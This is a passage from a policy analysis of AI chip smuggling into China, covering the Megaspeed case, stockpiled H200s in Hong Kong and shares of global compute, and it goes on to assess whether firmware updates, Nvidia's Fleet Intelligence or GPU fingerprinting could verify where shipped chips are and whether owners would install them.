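- **Purchases by universities and research institutes.** Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, inside much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.
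- **Shipments through third countries.** Kondi identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **Companies with hidden owners.** The example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The university purchases averaged about $30,000 per chip. At that price the 50 shipments would have contained around 450 chips, so the first two routes together account for about 500, a tiny fraction of the estimated total. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because the records cover a short period and only some of them name the chip. The findings are good evidence of how chips reach China but weak evidence of how many do.

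### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 would amount to roughly 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most appear to be Blackwells.

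The gap does not prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China, since some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed said in a December 2025 statement that six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (quoted in China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia said it had investigated and debunked the allegations.

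US investigators kept pursuing the case. The Commerce Department had noticed suspicious activity in 2024, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The case later became a criminal investigation under the Justice Department. It drew much wider attention in late 2026, after Jensen Huang acknowledged a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him.

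Soeriaatmadja (2026) reports in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police raided the subsidiary after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips, and found empty server racks and no chips. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters investigation of Chinese financing records that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many in Shanghai. The records link the equipment to companies connected to Alice Huang but do not identify the processors.

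By December 2026 the United States had put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist, and the data center operator DayOne had cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). On December 8, Holt's *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips* (2026) reported criminal charges against an executive who had worked with Megaspeed. Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Two years after the investigation began, no public record shows where the 50,000 chips are.

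Crawford cites reports that part of Megaspeed's business is renting computing capacity to Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies. This involves no smuggling, since a chip used this way can stay in the Malaysian data center listed in its paperwork. Such rentals were generally legal until the United States imposed new licensing requirements in November 2026, and none of the smuggling estimates include them.

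### Chips approved for China and chips stored in Hong Kong

China also acquires chips legally. At the end of 2025, the legally bought and domestically made chips held by Chinese companies made up just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of that capacity. Most of these chips are probably in mainland China, though no public source lists them by site.

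The United States then began approving sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

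EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS tables dated May 11, 2026 mark the chip transactions "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips. AMD had approval to sell 75,000 chips to each of four buyers, two of them subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

China's government has also held up deliveries. In November 2026, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland (carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The government, which wants to limit China's dependence on American technology, had let in only some of the chips, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also reached the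 mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The chips in Hong Kong may not be the ones that BIS approved. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most about 580,000 from Nvidia, slightly fewer than the reported stockpile. EconoTimes also notes a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licenses. BIS may have approved more sales after May, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. Reuters did not say who owns the chips or under which licenses they were exported.

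The stockpile is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the capacity smuggled into China through 2025. If Beijing approved the imports, China's legally acquired capacity would rise by more than half from its end-of-2025 level. For now the chips are among the easier ones to locate because they are stored in one city, but they will be much harder to follow once their owners distribute them to mainland data centers.

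### Shares of the stock

The table divides the capacity at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e. It lists the Hong Kong chips separately because they reached the city later. Smuggled chips come out of the share that Epoch AI would otherwise assign to smaller owners, so if smuggling was at the top of its range, those owners' share would fall from 14% to about 9%.

| Holder | Share of capacity | What is known about location |
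|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | The owners know. Public maps cover only some sites, and some are outside the United States. |
| CoreWeave | 4% | The company knows. Outsiders can estimate the total from its power capacity. |
| xAI | 3% | Nearly all in two data centers in the Memphis area. |
| Chinese companies, through legal purchases | Just over 5% | Probably mostly in mainland China, with no public list of sites. |
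| Holders of chips smuggled into China | About 3% (range 1.5–8%) | Mostly unknown, beyond being in China. |
| All other owners | About 14% | Varies by owner, with no complete list. |
| – Smaller clouds and national projects | Cannot be estimated separately; may be most of the 14% | Operators usually know. Nvidia may know only the first buyer. |
| – Governments and universities | Cannot be estimated | Individual owners know, but no public total exists. |
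| Server makers, distributors and resellers | Cannot be estimated; overlaps with the groups above | Sellers' own records, which nobody combines. |
| H200s awaiting import to China (November 2026) | Not in the 2025 total; about 1% of the late-2026 stock | Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. |

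## Can an update give shipped chips a verifiable identity and location?

An update could probably give Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips a verifiable identity and location. These chips already contain secret keys, and they make up about 97% of the computing capacity that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Researchers have used the H100's built-in proof of identity in a basic remote location check. But no public evidence shows such a check running across a large fleet, and the software Nvidia offers today can prove the identity only of Blackwell and newer chips. There is much less public evidence that an update would work for Nvidia's older Ampere chips or for chips from AMD, Google and Amazon.

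### What an update has to work with

An update can't easily give a chip the secret key it needs to prove its identity. A server can identify a chip remotely only if that chip can do something no other chip can. Manufacturers usually ensure this by putting a different private key in each chip at the factory and recording the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature. A manufacturer could send a new key to a chip that lacks one, but it wouldn't know which chip had received the key, or whether the recipient was a chip at all. IAPS's proposed scheme requires each chip to have a unique key stored in a secure module. IAPS thinks a firmware update could probably allow the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips to be used this way.

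Once a chip has a key, attestation is a short exchange:

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip combines the number with a measurement of the firmware it is running, signs the result with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurement with the expected value.

The random number must be new each time. Otherwise a holder could record one good reply, move the chip and play the recording back.

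The chip's firmware has to carry out this exchange when an outside server requests it, and resist attempts by the chip's holder to undo the update. Manufacturers sign their firmware, so a chip that accepts only signed firmware won't run a version the holder wrote. The holder may still be able to reinstall an older official version that lacks the location check or has a known security flaw. A chip can block this with a version counter that only goes up. If a shipped chip has no such counter, the server can still detect old firmware from the signed measurement, unless the flaw lets the holder falsify that measurement.

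The chip then needs a network connection. An AI chip normally reaches the internet through the server it is installed in, and an operator that keeps its machines offline would have to open a connection for the check. A chip still in its box can't respond, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method provides little information between export and installation. The check would get no response from the 600,000 or so H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, whatever firmware they had.

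Finally, there must be trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known locations. These can be ordinary machines, preferably connected directly to a data center's fiber and stripped of unnecessary software to make them harder to attack. The landmark can do the timing, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

### How a reply time becomes a distance

GPS would give a more precise location, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. A delay-based check relies instead on the speed of light. If a landmark sends a message and receives the chip's signed reply after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* can be no more than:

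*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, and dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond.

IAPS used real network measurements to work through an example in which a Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, or 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip is at most 200 × 9.33 / 2 = 933 km from Osaka. This limit is more than double the real distance of about 400 km because internet traffic rarely takes a straight line and equipment along the way adds delay. IAPS still judges the limit tight enough to make it implausible that the chip is in China.

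Now suppose the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The round trip to Osaka takes 48.48 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 4,848 km of Osaka. That range includes most of China, but also all of Japan. A reply this slow can't rule out smuggling, as a faster one can, but it doesn't prove it either, so it is at most a reason to investigate.

The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to the distance limit, at 100 km per millisecond. A signature that took 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 km unless the landmark could reliably subtract the signing time. The operator can't solve this by letting the server's main processor answer quickly and having the chip prove its identity later, because the check would then locate the server, and the chip could be somewhere else.

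Slow connections also produce inconclusive results for chips that are where they should be. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

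Landmarks therefore need to be close to the chips and well connected, especially near borders. IAPS suggests several each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, regions that are far from the countries US rules restrict. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one for each major city or subregion. Gdansk in Poland, for example, is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so even a landmark in Gdansk would need to receive a chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

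### What each generation of chips allows

| Chips | Evidence of a usable key | What an update could add | What would need new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | Unclear | Monitoring, but perhaps no proof of identity | A factory-installed key, if the chip lacks one |
| Nvidia Hopper | Yes, used for attestation in a special secure mode | Attestation in ordinary use and a delay-based check | Stronger physical protection for the key |
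| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, used for attestation in ordinary use | A delay-based check | Stronger physical protection for the key |
| AMD Instinct | Likely, but not confirmed | Probably attestation and a delay-based check | Unknown |
| Google TPU | Indirect, from reports that Google tracks its own chips | A way for outsiders to confirm Google's records | Unknown |
| Amazon Trainium | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

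Blackwell is the best-documented case. According to Nvidia, these chips can measure their own state and sign the measurements using certificates stored on the device, which trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with reference values created along with each firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. To check location too, an update would mainly have to add timing of the chip's communication with a server. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing such a check using its own servers, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell.

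Hopper matters more than Blackwell by number of chips, since Nvidia had sold more than twice as many Hoppers by October 2025. Intel (2026) lists both the H100, a Hopper chip, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, as supporting remote attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's work even from the machine's operator. But according to Nvidia's setup guide *RPM Installation*, the company's monitoring software supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips running outside confidential-computing mode, and works with Hopper only without attestation.

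Hopper chips can sign an attestation in one mode, so in the other they probably lack the necessary software or firmware rather than a key. If Nvidia supplied that code, the share of its shipped chips that could prove their identity in ordinary use would rise from 27% to 89%, and the share of capacity from 56% to 97%.

The H100 prototype, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as a rudimentary version of the delay-based check, supports this reading. Its landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The prototype is good evidence that a chip already on the market can take part in a location check without new hardware or purpose-built landmarks, but weak evidence of how accurate the check would be across thousands of data centers or how well it would resist a holder who is trying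 to cheat.

Ampere is the Nvidia generation for which it is unclear whether an update could provide a verifiable identity. IAPS notes that Nvidia GPUs contain a system processor that can perform cryptographic operations, citing a presentation from 2020, the year Nvidia released the A100, an Ampere chip. But the processor can identify a chip only if it has a secret key that Nvidia can match to that chip. Nvidia's list of chips that its monitoring software supports goes back only to Hopper, the generation after Ampere. The answer matters relatively little, because the roughly one million Ampere chips in Epoch AI's count provide only about 3% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips.

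IAPS said in 2024 that AMD's GPUs "likely" include a security processor that could support location attestation. Only AMD's engineers or documents could confirm this for particular models.

Google may already do something similar with its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report, citing two sources, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its TPUs across its data centers to protect against theft and other security breaches. If so, Google has solved much of the practical problem for about 6 million chips. The chips would still count as untracked, because a regulator would have to rely on Google to report the results. An update would need to let an outside server check the identity and timing independently, and the Reuters sources did not describe the hardware in enough detail to show whether an update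 could do this.

Amazon's Trainium is the least certain case. IAPS's discussion of existing security hardware covers only Nvidia and AMD, and nothing comparable to the Reuters report describes how Amazon tracks its chips. If a Trainium chip had no usable key, Amazon could attest the server around it instead, but that would be weaker evidence because someone could remove the chip and leave the server in place.

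An update can't add some features. A GPS receiver, an antenna or better physical protection for a key would have to be built in during manufacturing. A chip that shuts itself down when it can't verify its location would need a trustworthy way to measure the time since its last successful check. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), doing this securely may require more extensive changes to the chips than a location check does.

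### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a retrofit that owners of shipped chips can install today. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and had made it generally available by May 2026. It is free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia data center chips. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tested it before release.

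Nvidia presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and it sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. The data covers power use, temperature, how busy the chips are, memory and network errors, and which driver and firmware versions are installed. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the service also checks each chip's identity and firmware every day, or whenever the operator asks.

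Nvidia's documented method of recording location is much weaker than a delay-based check. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1 describes "compute zones", which are groups of machines in the same data center, state or country. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned until the customer puts it in a zone, and the guide doesn't mention measuring delays. Used this way, the software can provide strong evidence that a particular Blackwell exists and is running genuine firmware, but the chip's recorded location is whatever the customer entered.

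Nvidia may collect more than the guide describes. In December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether that could help prevent smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia declined to answer directly and said known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing capacity.

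Nvidia changed its position within weeks, after the Megaspeed case drew attention to its sales in Southeast Asia. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it now described as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software remains optional for everyone else. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia who would gladly promise to install it if that helped get purchases approved.

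Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the time. That is about 1% of the 10.3 million AI chips Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its total deliveries by November 2026. Some of the 100,000 may be Hoppers, which the software monitors but can't attest. The new requirement could raise the total considerably, since neoclouds may hold most of the computing capacity outside the seven largest owners and China. The announcement doesn't specify whether the requirement applies to machines neoclouds already have or only to new purchases.

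An auditor would also need to know where the evidence came from. Customers can download an inventory report as a spreadsheet file, which anyone can edit. BIS would get better evidence directly from Nvidia, or from a server that BIS trusted and that sent its own challenge to the chips.

### Fingerprints for chips without a usable key

A chip without a key might still be recognizable from small physical differences left by manufacturing. Tee and Happel developed a program that measures these differences and could replace a key in a delay-based check (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, 2026).

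A GPU contains many similar processing units. The program runs one thread (a sequence of instructions) on each unit, and the threads race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and over many rounds the results form a pattern that serves as a fingerprint.

A holder could defeat a fixed fingerprint by storing and replaying it. Tee and Happel therefore start the program from a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server could later send the chip an unused seed from that record, check the reply against the recorded fingerprint, and time the reply.

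They rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. Matching a single run to the closest record identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of the two runs raised this to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

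These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips is a very small sample. If the program confused one pair of chips in every 100,000, the test would almost certainly have missed it, yet in a stock of 10 million the program would confuse each chip with about 100 others. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to require more fingerprints per chip. They also say researchers still need to find out whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, changes temperature or is moved to another site.

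Timing is a more serious problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a message takes to cross an ocean. A holder who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip up to 2,900 km farther away without delaying the reply. Tee and Happel recognize the general danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to gain time. Until someone shortens the program or makes its running time very predictable, fingerprinting looks more useful for identifying chips than for locating them.

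Shipped chips also missed registration, which was supposed to happen before sale. Someone would have to record their fingerprints where they are now, while a trusted person confirmed which physical chip was running the program. Otherwise a holder could register a chip in Shanghai under the serial number of one in Singapore. A large cloud company could probably register its chips during normal maintenance, but a smuggler would not register theirs voluntarily. Tee and Happel tested only H200s, which already have keys, so it is still unknown how well the method would work on the Ampere or AMD chips that might need it.

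### Cost and time

The published cost estimates are small compared with the value of the chips. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed a few dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to operate.

Later estimates from the same institute are for a much larger network. Transformer reports 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use that range and add less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Even at $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost only about $1.20 a year for each AI chip Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025.

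These figures cover the manufacturer's firmware and the landmarks, but not what operators would spend testing an update, scheduling it around customers' work and installing it on thousands of servers. They come from researchers who support location checks, not from a company that has built a full system. The real cost could be several times higher and still be minor for a chip that sells for $30,000 or more, so cost alone is unlikely to determine whether a retrofit happens.

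Estimates of the time needed are less certain. According to Transformer, one IAPS estimate is that the work could take as little as six months. Critics of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require location checks on exported chips, object that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That is a reasonable concern about future chips, but it doesn't apply to a retrofit, which has to use the chip's existing hardware. Fleet Intelligence reached general release about five months after it was announced, though its development must have started earlier and the published version has no delay-based check.

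### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it legislated.

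Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, gives a very different account of Nvidia's view. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published in November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this account comes from Foster alone. He said the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

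Other evidence makes the account plausible. In 2025 Nvidia acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited data, including location. Foster had earlier told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is directly on the chip. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, did not think the update would be much work.

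Trade associations demand that the technology first be "validated at a global deployment scale". CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. A staged rollout would avoid the problem. Nvidia could run the check on chips in its own data centers and those of a few willing cloud companies, publish how often the check failed to clear a chip that was in the right place, and then expand.

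Nvidia already offers the identity check as a commercial service on Blackwell, so calling it infeasible is hard to defend. The delay-based check can fairly be called untested, since the public evidence consists of a prototype, network measurements and Nvidia's statements about its own work. IAPS, which favors the technology, acknowledged that the cryptographic part of its proposal still needed detailed design. The case for feasibility is also strongest when the chip's owner cooperates. Tee and Happel point out that the keys are held in Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. The firmware may therefore be secure enough for a cloud company protecting its customers but not against a smuggler who owns the machine.

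### Limits against a determined holder

IAPS divides chip holders into three groups by how much they would spend on cheating and how much they would mind being caught. US technology companies would spend little and badly want to avoid being caught. A shell company might spend a good deal but still hope to stay hidden. A hostile government might not care who found out. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter the first group and probably the second, and to make cheating more expensive for the third.

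The easiest way to evade the check is not to respond. A landmark gets no response from a chip that has never received the update, just as it gets none from one that is switched off or broken. A missing response is suspicious only if the chip used to respond or a registry shows that it should.

A holder can also interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies makes the possible area larger, so the chip is not cleared and may attract attention. Speeding them up is more dangerous, because private connections faster than the ordinary internet can make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. A regulator could respond by calculating the limit from the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed, but honest owners would get more inconclusive results. In the earlier example, the limit for the chip in Tokyo would grow from 933 km to 1,400 km, just far enough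 to include Shanghai. IAPS's trials with real network measurements suggest that this stricter standard might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

The landmarks are another weak point, because anyone who took control of one could falsify its measurements. Placing landmarks outside countries that might interfere reduces this risk but puts them farther from some chips.

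Extracting a chip's secret key would let a holder answer location checks from one place while the chip was in another. Extraction takes specialized equipment and skill, and each chip has its own key, so hiding 10,000 chips this way would mean repeating the work 10,000 times. A firmware flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of a given model could make this possible with far less work. Nvidia could release a fix, but a holder exploiting the flaw would have no reason to install it.

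## Would owners of shipped chips install such an update?

Most owners would probably install a location update if they needed it to keep buying chips or to keep their customers, but few have volunteered so far. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covered a little over 100,000 chips at the end of November 2026, six and a half months after the general release reported in Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia supplied more than 4 million chips in that time, if Fubon Research's estimate for 2026 is right. Holders of smuggled chips have good reason never to install an update, so how useful it is against them depends on how many other owners install it.

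### Who controls the firmware in a data center

Nvidia writes and signs the firmware for its chips but doesn't install it. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro usually test a new version with the rest of the machine and package it for their customers. The data center operator then decides whether and when to install it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* treats the operator's choice as a principle, saying the company patches "with the user's knowledge and consent."

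Cloud customers normally can't change the firmware on the chips they rent, so one decision by Microsoft or CoreWeave can determine whether hundreds of thousands of chips get the update.

Some of an Nvidia chip's firmware comes with the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the chip, and loads each time the driver starts. The rest is stored in permanent memory on the circuit board and has to be updated separately. A location check that came with the driver would spread more easily than one that operators had to write to the board.

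Manufacturers typically release new firmware a few times a year, and operators often skip versions that don't fix a problem they have. Nvidia supports some data center drivers for three years so that customers can stay on a version that works.

Downtime is one reason owners might delay an update. The operator has to move work off a server before updating it and usually has to restart the server afterwards, which takes eight chips out of use on a typical H100 machine. An hour offline is only about 0.01% of a year, but stopping one server can interrupt a large training job running across thousands of chips, so operators prefer to combine updates with other maintenance.

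A bad update could cost much more. Operators test drivers, firmware and networking software as a set, and a new version of one can slow the others down or crash them. A careful operator tries the update on a few servers first and extends it to the rest over several weeks.

Some data centers also keep their machines off the internet. Staff there would have to carry the update in, and the chips still couldn't respond to an outside server. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund points out that the bill offers these sites alternatives, including on-site audits and certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.

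Large operators can update quickly when they want to. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change settings and data. It was therefore willing to update firmware during one of its most important projects.

Other server owners can take years to install an update. In February 2023, ransomware hit more than 3,000 servers running VMware's ESXi software through a flaw that VMware had fixed two years earlier. The two cases suggest that a few big companies could finish within months while many small owners took much longer, though neither case measures how fast GPU firmware spreads. Because seven companies own more than three-quarters of AI computing capacity, an update could cover most of the capacity long before it reached most owners.

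### Ways to get owners to update

Manufacturers and governments have several ways to put pressure on owners, and each one misses somebody.

| Lever | Owners it reaches | Owners it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers that run only on updated firmware | Those who need new features or support for new AI software | Those content with an old driver, and those who update but block the check's connection |
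| Warranty and support | Those with support contracts or chips under warranty | Many second-hand buyers, owners of older chips, and smugglers |
| Cloud contracts | Cloud companies whose customers ask for the update | Companies that use their own chips, and clouds whose customers prefer secrecy |
| Conditions on future purchases | Growing cloud companies, server makers and resellers | Those who have stopped buying, changed supplier or buy through new shell companies |
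| Conditions on export licenses | Buyers in countries that need a license | Owners in the United States, and buyers who avoid the licensing system |

Nvidia could make new drivers require the new firmware without help from any government. Pressure on owners to update would build slowly, since their old drivers would keep working until they wanted software that required newer ones. Nvidia would also have to keep fixing security flaws in the old drivers, or data centers that declined the update would be open to attack.

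Making the update a warranty condition would do little to get it onto smuggled chips, because their holders can get repairs elsewhere. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips. Cloud contracts look more promising for legally held chips, because a few large customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent many of them and could ask cloud providers to install the update.

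Nvidia's influence is greatest over owners who want more chips. While demand exceeds supply, its allocations help decide which cloud companies can grow. According to The Information, neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers, with each one's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips (relayed in Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia had reportedly already cut its list of authorized customers in Asia by July, after sending field inspectors and calling customers to check that their businesses were genuine (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Companies that accept this much scrutiny would probably accept a firmware update too.

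Nvidia's new requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence also relies on the neoclouds' need for more chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the requirement as a condition of buying chips, but notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of covered models or consequences for operators that decline.

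To cover older chips this way, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that respond with all the chips the customer had previously bought. Otherwise an operator could enroll its new servers and leave out the old ones. Under this condition, Megaspeed would have had to explain its 50,000 unaccounted-for chips before it could order more. The comparison works less well for small orders through resellers, where Nvidia may not know who the customer is.

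The US government could attach the same condition to export licenses. Martin reports that rules issued in November 2026 require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The government could require buyers there to update their existing chips before receiving new ones.

### What regulators could infer from silence

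All these measures work best on owners with nothing to hide. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would burden responsible US companies but do little to disrupt bad actors, who already use resellers and complex financing to hide the end user. Supporters can reply that when most honest owners' chips respond to a check, those that don't look more suspicious.

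Suppose a manufacturer has sold 1,000,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 1% of them, or 10,000. If 95% of the other 990,000 chips respond and none of the diverted ones do, the chips that don't respond will include 49,500 that were never diverted and 10,000 that were. About one in six of the chips that don't respond will have been diverted, compared with one in a hundred of all the chips sold.

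In general, if a share *d* of the chips is diverted and a share *r* of the honest ones respond, the diverted share of the silent chips is:

*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*))

The result depends heavily on the response rate. The table keeps diversion at 1%.

| Honest chips that respond | Silent honest chips | Silent diverted chips | Diverted share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980,100 | 10,000 | 1% |
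| 50% | 495,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 80% | 198,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 990 | 10,000 | 91% |

If only 1% of chips report, roughly Fleet Intelligence's coverage in November 2026, a chip's failure to report is almost no evidence that it was diverted. Even at 80% coverage, an inspector would have to trace about 20 non-reporting chips to find a diverted one. Most of the benefit comes from persuading the last few honest owners to install the update, since each one who ignores it makes diverted chips harder to pick out. That is the best answer to Hoefer's complaint about burdening companies nobody suspects.

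Diversion may also be more common than 1%. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China equals about 4.5% of the AI chips Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025. If none of the smuggled chips responded and 95% of the others did, about half of the chips that didn't respond would be smuggled.

A regulator could narrow the list further by asking owners why their chips haven't responded. If audits accounted for 40,000 of the 49,500 silent chips in the example that were not diverted, just over half of the remaining silent chips would be diverted ones. The regulator could also check whole orders. A few silent chips among thousands are probably broken or switched off, but an order of 2,400 H100s from which no chip has ever responded would be worth a visit. Large groups of chips can also be silent without having been diverted, for instance because they are still in a warehouse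 or on an isolated network.

If chips don't respond, investigators may be able to tell which sale to look into, provided someone has linked serial numbers to buyers, but not where the chips went. A response also doesn't show who is using a chip. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would pass a location check whether it was running cloud services for a US company or working for an intermediary with ties to China.

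### Objections from China and other buyers

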